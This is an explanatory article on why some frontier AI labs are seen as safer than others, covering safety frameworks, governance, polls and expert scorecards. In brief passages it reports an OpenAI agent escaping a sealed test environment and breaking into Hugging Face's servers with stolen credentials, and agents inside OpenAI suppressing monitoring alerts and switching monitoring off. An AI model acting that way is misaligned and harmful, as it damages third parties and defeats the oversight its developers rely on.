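# Why some AI labs are seen as safer than others: reputation, published disclosures and the turnover of safety staff

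## What does it mean to call one AI lab safer than another?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Comparisons often also include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. Members of OpenAI's safety staff left to start Anthropic as a rival, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes.

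Engineers choosing an employer, businesses choosing a supplier and legislators deciding whom to believe at a hearing all have reason to compare AI labs on safety. A lab's safety reputation is what a given audience believes about how careful the lab is compared with others. Reputations differ between audiences partly because the audiences see different evidence and partly because they mean different things by "safer".

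### Four meanings of "safer"

The simplest meaning is that one lab's products are safer than another's. A safe chatbot does not give dangerous medical advice, feed a user's paranoia or coach someone towards suicide. At least eight US states have sued OpenAI over such harms, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026); OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. Labs also write down how they want their models to behave. When OpenAI revised its public document on this, the Model Spec, in October 2026, it conceded that its current models did not yet fully meet it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

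A lab with a well-behaved chatbot may still be careless about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack with no human directing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can compare labs by counting events of that size, so judging a lab on catastrophic risk means looking at whether it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them.

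"Safer" can also describe the company as an organisation. Part of this is security, above all the protection of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The other part is governance, which covers who makes decisions, who may object, and whether an objection changes anything. Evidence on these points is often hard to interpret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the scale was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. An outsider cannot tell how much of that number reflects diligence and how much reflects earlier neglect.

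Finally, people call a lab safe when they trust it to keep its promises. A single company's record can be mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed early, in October, by Anthropic's own assessment. But in February Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy and retreated from its promise to pause training or release if safeguards are inadequate.

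A lab can lead in one of these senses and trail in another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard, an outside body's published grading of several labs on stated criteria. Its panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used varied outside testers, but ranked Anthropic ahead of it in every other domain, including governance. The panel also advised OpenAI to end its executives' power to override its own safety advisers. On this reading, OpenAI was the best at looking for danger but had weaker arrangements for acting on what it found.

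Whether a lab counts as safer therefore depends largely on what the person judging cares about. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks making AI safe mainly takes competence and real concern for the future, but that the outlook is grim for every lab if the problem is much harder than that. A lab can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough.

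### The documents labs publish

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing every stage. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards.

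Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary. Because Anthropic writes the policy itself, it can also change it, though it publishes a log of its changes.

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report that a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI committed in 2025 to keep publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier release. Anthropic has added the Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a system card covers test results and safeguards, while a Risk Report also assesses the overall level of risk and gives the company's reasons for going ahead.

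An incident report is a lab's public account of harm or unauthorised action by one of its models. The best-known case, from July 2026, involved an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. The agent got out of a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports on it.

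### Who does the safety work, and who can stop a release

Labs use the word "safety" for several kinds of team. Alignment teams research how to get models to act as people intend. Other teams work on the safety of products already in use. OpenAI (2025) described its platform safety staff as writing usage policies, monitoring users and models, taking enforcement action, and passing what they learn to colleagues who work on earlier stages. Security teams protect the model weights and the company's networks.

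Preparedness is OpenAI's name for the work of assessing catastrophic risks from its models, and other labs have similar teams. The duties OpenAI first set out for its Preparedness team, in December 2023, were research, capability tests, monitoring and forecasting of risks, and regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

The boundaries between these teams change. In May 2024, OpenAI had separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Less than a year later, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

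Safety teams mostly advise. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI turned into an independent body under the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, receives briefings on the safety tests for major releases.

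OpenAI's arrangements may change. By August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

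At Anthropic the decision falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

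Less is clear about other labs. The Future of Life Institute's panel could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure that ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Amodei has proposed legislation that would give some of this power to regulators, who could block a model's release or even its training.

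### What outsiders can and cannot see

Most of the evidence that would settle which lab is safer is held inside the labs. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what such assessors may have access to, depending on the evaluation, none of which is available to readers of a system card: saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the engineers responsible.

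Labs also edit what they publish. Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports before releasing them and promises to acknowledge each redaction. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its findings to protect safety or its intellectual property. Some of this is sensible, since a full account of how a model helps someone work with a pathogen would be dangerous. But readers usually can't check a lab's reasons for withholding something.

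Compliance is also hard to check, because outsiders often depend on labs to disclose their own lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several requirements of its own policy that it did not fully meet in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. The public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them, and a lab that had missed more requirements but disclosed nothing would appear more compliant.

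Working at a lab does not guarantee a clear view of its safety practices either. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Labs also have trouble judging one another. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on how careful its competitors are, and it admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether those commitments apply. OpenAI says it makes its own safety choices without knowing whether other labs hold to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

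People therefore judge a lab's safety by indirect evidence. They read its published policies and reports, or coverage of them. They also note incidents, consult scorecards and polls, and watch who leaves, because they assume that departing safety researchers have seen things outsiders cannot. Each audience relies on a different combination of these sources.

The general public knows a lab mainly through its chatbot and the news. Customers can also test the product on their own work and notice when it fails, but this tells them little about weapons testing or the security of the weights. Expert raters read far more widely. The Future of Life Institute's seven panellists, for example, used public material such as model cards, research papers and benchmark results, as well as the companies' answers to a survey. Their evidence ended on 3 June 2026, some weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

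People who work in AI can have the closest view, at least of their own employer. Anthropic has committed to showing its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Staff who move between labs have some sense of how each one operates, though confidentiality may limit what they can share.

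Governments also rely on what labs choose to disclose, even though they can investigate and sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety and called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

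### Being safe, being seen as safe and being open about risk

The California case involves a lab's safety, its reputation for safety and its openness about risk, which are easy to confuse. Safety depends on how likely the lab's models and conduct are to cause harm. Reputation depends on what an audience believes, and openness depends on what the lab discloses, including information it would rather withhold.

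In his complaint, Bonta cited two of OpenAI's own reports. In the first, the company disclosed that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. In the second, it found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta also alleged that the full extent of the danger is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. Both complaints can be fair, since a company can disclose a lot and still withhold something important. But a more secretive lab would not have given the state this material, and publishing it probably made OpenAI look less safe to the state's lawyers.

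Expert raters can instead press labs to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute's panel marked down Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for having no published safety framework, and told both to publish one. Graders who work largely from public documents can give little credit for undisclosed precautions, so a poor grade may mean that a lab is careless, that it discloses little, or both.

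## What does the public think of the labs, and why?

Americans are evenly split on AI but dislike the companies that make it. In a survey of 1–5 October 2026, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In July, 23% of people in battleground congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). In Britain, 59% view AI companies unfavourably, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

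Few Americans think the companies act on their behalf. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

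These questions treat AI companies as a group. A lab can gain from a better safety record only if people can tell it from its rivals. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open-ended questions from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. Asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six named AI companies, most respondents had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

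### Polls that compare the labs by name

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. In 2026 Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios. Republicans' and Democrats' scores for Anthropic differed by 1 point. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point in 2024.

The Harris Poll (2026) drew up its list of 100 companies by asking 6,226 people, on 15–22 December 2025, to name the companies they thought had the best and worst reputations. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, it asked another 18,523 people which of the 100 they knew. Each person then rated two companies they were "very" or "somewhat" familiar with on six dimensions of reputation. About 325 people rated each company.

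Another poll went much worse for both labs. On 2–4 May 2026, the firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by mobile text and landline, asking which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with only 10%. Voters also gave their general view of each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI all had net ratings between −20 and −42, meaning negative views outnumbered positive ones by that many points. Veleonis advises clients on technology and public opinion, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies have a trust problem. The sample and dates are public, though, and the low ratings fit Navigator's findings.

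Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) shows that many people know little about Anthropic. Of 1,690 adults surveyed on 18–19 June, 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. When asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 14% chose Anthropic, 30% chose the US government, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Because respondents were choosing between a company and the government, their answers do not show whether they trust Anthropic more than OpenAI.

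Other polls ask about the labs' leaders. In the co/efficient poll, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a net rating of −33 and OpenAI's Sam Altman −51. Amodei did worse than Altman in an August CNBC/Generation Lab poll, which asked Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Altman. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* gives the figure for Amodei as about 76% and the sample as 1,088 people.

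Age may explain part of the reversal, since Gallup (2026) found that young adults had cooled towards AI more than other Americans. The answer options probably matter too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best in the CNBC poll, with 35% trusting him and 65% not. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know". If so, someone who had never heard of Amodei would have had little choice but to say they did not trust him.

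YouGov returned to the subject on 13 November 2026 with a question about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). The answers therefore cannot show whether people trust Amodei more than Altman, or one lab more than another.

### Why Anthropic can rank 15th and still be unpopular

Harris and co/efficient asked different people different questions. Harris measured general reputation, which covers far more than safety, and asked only people who already knew the company they were rating. co/efficient surveyed registered voters in general, 60% of whom rarely or never use AI tools.

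Suppose, as a made-up example, that a quarter of voters know a lab well, and among them positive views outnumber negative ones by 40 points. The other three quarters know only that it makes AI, and among them negative views lead by 40 points. A poll of people familiar with the lab gives it +40, while a poll of all voters gives it −20 (a quarter of +40 plus three quarters of −40). Both polls are accurate, and their results differ only because they cover different people.

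This is a selection effect, meaning that the rule for choosing who answers changes the result. It can also reverse the order of two labs, as real data show. The polling firm Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each of a long list of brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the firm's results for March and April 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

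| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a lot or some | 17% | 32% |
| Trust not much or not at all | 9% | 23% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 73% | 44% |
| Net trust among all adults | +8 | +9 |
| Net trust among people with an opinion | +31 | +16 |

Nearly twice as many people trust OpenAI as trust Anthropic, but the two are level on net trust, the share who trust a lab minus the share who distrust it. Among people who have an opinion of each lab, Anthropic is well ahead. Harris makes roughly this comparison by asking only people who know the company. Questions that let people pick only one company, like co/efficient's, favour famous names. Few people choose a lab they have never heard of, and someone who thinks well of Anthropic but better of Google counts only for Google.

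People who have heard of Anthropic also differ from the rest of the public. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters with YouGov on 13–20 March. Of these voters, 47% had heard of Anthropic, 74% of OpenAI and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know a company the researchers had invented, so few were ticking names at random. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less, and about 12 points higher among men than among women.

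Those groups tend to trust AI brands more. Laughlin reports average net trust of 17.9 among college graduates and 8.3 among people without a degree. Harris weights each company's raters to match the adult population on key demographics, which only partly corrects this problem. Weighting can correct the share of men among Anthropic's raters, for example, but it still counts only men who already know the company.

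Selection does not fully explain Harris's order, because YouGov also limits its brand ratings to people who are aware of each brand and got the reverse order. In July 2026, ChatGPT scored 22.4 for general likability and Claude 15.2. One likely reason for the difference is that YouGov asked about the products and Harris about the companies. In Morning Consult's US figures, net trust was 18 for ChatGPT but only about 9 for OpenAI, so many people seem to like the chatbot more than the company. YouGov's raters also probably included more people with only a vague impression of Claude, because they only had to have heard of a brand, while Harris's had to be familiar with it.

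### The Pentagon dispute

Many people attribute Anthropic's good reputation to its public fight with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 March that some of Anthropic's investors were heartened by a surge in goodwill towards the company for standing by its principles. Investors have a financial interest in the company's reputation, so their account needs checking against polls.

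In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argues that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so on paper Anthropic had the protection it claimed to be fighting for. But Anthropic said that legal wording in the Pentagon's latest offer would let the military disregard the safeguards at will, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

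The dispute was public by 16 February, when a betting market opened on whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would ban Claude (HackerNoon, *$14 Billion or Your Soul*, 2026). Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, a day before the deadline. Sources differ on when Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that could stop military contractors from using its products. Failure First (2026) dates the decision to 27 February, while Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) places it in March. He may have announced it on the first date and formalized it later. OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon drew a protest in Washington on 6 March. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026).

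When the pollster Change Research described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, but Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

But far fewer people had followed the story themselves. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Anthropic's refusal, and found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot. A poll that explains a dispute before asking about it measures how people would react if they knew the facts, not whether the company's reputation has changed.

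### Did the dispute raise Anthropic's standing?

The timing of the Harris survey makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon affected its rating. The ratings survey ran for 19 days, and 13 of them had passed before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Some people who answered late may have had the refusal in mind, and others may have seen the earlier coverage. Harris's published method does not include the number of people who answered each day. The dispute also cannot explain why Anthropic was on the list, because Harris had collected the nominations in December.

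Anthropic also has no earlier Harris score for comparison, because it first entered the poll in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Its 15th place may reflect a rise in February or an opinion that people familiar with the company already held.

The small gap between the parties is also hard to interpret. Democrats would be expected to score Anthropic much higher than Republicans did if admiration for its stand had produced its high rank, and they didn't. But Republicans rate most other AI companies more highly than Democrats do, so the dispute might have cancelled out that usual lead by pleasing Democrats and annoying Republicans. That would have changed who liked Anthropic without necessarily raising its overall score. Opinion may also have hardened along party lines after Harris finished polling. On 25 February, Republicans who knew of the dispute were fairly evenly divided, with 44% calling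 penalties against Anthropic necessary for national security and 39% calling them government overreach.

Another explanation is Anthropic's product, Claude. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents had used it in the previous 30 days, compared with 45% for ChatGPT, but its users tend to like it. In YouGov's data for March to July 2026, Claude had the highest satisfaction score among current and former users of AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026). In the American Customer Satisfaction Index, however, Claude and ChatGPT both scored 73, behind Google's Gemini at 76, according to Newsbomb's *Gemini, ChatGPT ή Claude*.

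People who use AI more seem to view AI companies more favourably. In the British poll, daily users were the only group in which favourable views of AI companies outnumbered unfavourable ones, while 76% of people who did not use AI viewed the companies unfavourably. If many of the people who rated Anthropic in the Harris poll were satisfied customers, the company could have ranked well without any dispute. Views of the companies could also affect use, since people who dislike AI companies have a reason to avoid their products.

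The effect of advertising is harder to test. A campaign could make a company both better known and better liked. To isolate that effect, a pollster would need to compare people who saw the adverts with similar people who did not. None of the polls described here published such a comparison.

The dispute with the government probably won Anthropic some admirers, but the polls do not show a broad rise in its standing. The best evidence comes from Morning Consult, which asked the same question before and after the dispute. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 points for Gemini, and fell by 2.2 points for OpenAI. Even if the dispute caused all of Anthropic's gain, the gain was small, and Google gained more without any comparable stand against the government. An average over all adults could still hide a larger change among people who follow AI news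 closely. Several of Slingshot's respondents praised Anthropic for its position on military use and surveillance.

### How much of public opinion is about safety?

Very little of the public's opinion of AI labs concerns differences in safety between them. People worry about dangerous AI when a pollster describes it to them. In Verasight's survey, 48% were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, and 46% about systems that humans can no longer control or shut down. Support for making companies publish the safety tests of their most powerful systems was 89%. But people can hold these views without knowing which lab tests its models more carefully.

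Without prompting, people talk more about everyday harms than catastrophic ones. When co/efficient asked voters how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job loss and 32% misinformation. Laughlin reports a similar pattern from a 6 May survey that asked 1,048 adults which of 16 criticisms of AI companies they agreed with. Misinformation came first with 39%, followed by the threat to jobs with 38%. The criticism that AI products pose a real risk of ending human civilisation tied for last, at 20%. People who say that a company develops AI "responsibly" may well be thinking of jobs or fake videos.

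People's opinions of a lab often depend on what they already think of its parent company or owner. Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had an average net rating of +20 in the co/efficient poll, and voters knew them for search, shopping, devices and office software. Google's small lead on responsible AI probably owes more to that familiarity than to anything Google DeepMind has published about its models. Slingshot found that people's views of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended less on the product than on how they already felt about xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

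A safety failure can still provoke a strong reaction if it is easy to understand. Slingshot told respondents that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response, from 34%, was outrage and disgust, and it was shared by groups that usually disagree. Another 13% had not heard of the incident. The incident concerned a product's behaviour towards ordinary people, which is much easier to judge than a lab's security or its tests for dangerous abilities.

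In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic risked a contract to keep two limits on how customers use its model. That is relevant to whether the company keeps its promises, but it is almost no evidence of how well Anthropic tests its models or protects their weights.

Many people also doubt the labs' motives when they talk about safety. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their industry, only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In Laughlin's figures, just 13% agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products. Amodei has called the industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). But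 Google and Microsoft have good ratings, which suggests that old resentment of technology companies is not the only cause.

The polls also leave out much of the evidence that specialists use. Morning Consult offered people 32 statements about AI companies, half positive and half negative, and none mentioned safety staff resigning. The Harris, co/efficient and Morning Consult surveys all ended before the Hugging Face attack in July, so their ratings of OpenAI cannot reflect it.

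## How do expert scorecards rank the labs, and what do they measure?

Expert scorecards use much of the evidence that polls leave out. The broadest is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The institute wants the index to change the labs' reputations as well as describe their conduct, because it hopes that public comparison will create "reputational pressure" on them to improve.

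### How the Institute makes the AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff chose 37 indicators. Each indicator is a topic on which they collect facts about every lab, such as whether it pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a lab has run on its current flagship models and the part outsiders played in them. Promises of future tests do not count.
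- Current harms (9) covers scores on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, the labelling of AI-made content, major incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how a lab's published policy deals with identifying, measuring, reducing and governing risk.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
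- Information sharing (10) covers what a lab publishes about its models, how it reports incidents and how it behaves when governments propose regulation.

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on major incidents and military use, both belong to current harms.

The staff then picked nine companies using a public leaderboard of model performance from 11 April 2026 and evidence of continued investment, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. On 20 April they sent the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters that labs rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections and the financial ties between labs and their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not answered.

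On 3 June the staff gave all the evidence to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or related fields. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure.

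The Institute converts each letter grade to a number, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the final score. Because each domain counts equally, the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

### The Summer 2026 grades

Anthropic came first and Mistral last. The table gives the domain grades of the five labs that this comparison follows most closely.

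| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

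Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

Much of Anthropic's lead comes from the documents it has published. It was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions its chatbot receives) and a specification of how its models should behave. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers also judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, though they criticised the company for retreating from its pause commitment.

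At the other end of the rankings, one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. xAI's failing grade for current harms reflected the sexualised images Grok had produced. Meta lost marks for governance because it was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none of the companies had obtained an independent review of their own safety tests, and developers sometimes paid the outsiders who tested their models.

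The reviewers graded against fixed standards, so a company can rank first without earning a good grade. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) introduces Anthropic as the world's safest AI company "according to independent experts who evaluate these things". Those experts had given it a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, and one of them called its plan for reducing that risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". They also criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 people. According to Krishan, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

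The panel's outlook also affects how low the grades are. Russell says companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", and another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Graders who take catastrophic risk this seriously will be hard on a company like Mistral, whose leaders play it down. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. A panel more worried about privacy or jobs might have graded the same evidence differently.

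A gap as small as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is no reason to think one company safer than the other. The 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss. If, hypothetically, five reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised Anthropic by a full letter in every domain out of favoritism, its score would rise by only 0.2 points. But the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

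### Changes between editions

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in the first edition of the Index in November 2024, seven in July 2025, eight that December and nine in July 2026.

Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, Anthropic stayed at C+ and OpenAI slipped from C+ to C. OpenAI's drop may be trivial. The Institute's table appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, though 2.30 would have been a C+. In one passage of the same report, the Institute calls 2.28 a C+. If the previous edition used the same boundaries, OpenAI could have lost its plus by falling 0.02 points.

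Other companies moved further. Meta rose from D to D+ and from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from D to F and from fourth to seventh. These changes alone do not show that conduct improved or worsened, because the Institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI had stopped answering the survey. The new indicator on incidents is particularly likely to matter for xAI, given the images its chatbot produced.

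### What SaferAI found in twelve safety frameworks

A panel may rate a lab highly on its overall record even if the lab's safety policy is vague. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, assesses only the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

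The scorecard used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, rating companies from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the results. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk), and the more important criteria counted for more within each area.

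Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, but a company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%, so the labs could do much better without inventing new policies.

A company scores higher for firm commitments ("we will") than for vague ones ("we may consider"), because outsiders can hold it to the firm ones. This helps to explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Meta describes how specific disasters might unfold and makes detailed promises about monitoring its models after release, whereas Google DeepMind often leaves itself discretion.

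A high score shows that a company has made clear promises, but it is little evidence of whether the company keeps them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues report this but grade each framework at face value. They also grade whether a company describes a process, but cannot tell whether the process works. A lab could earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that no model would ever reach it.

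G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. That could have biased the graders, but G42 could also have scored well simply because people who knew the criteria had advised it. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

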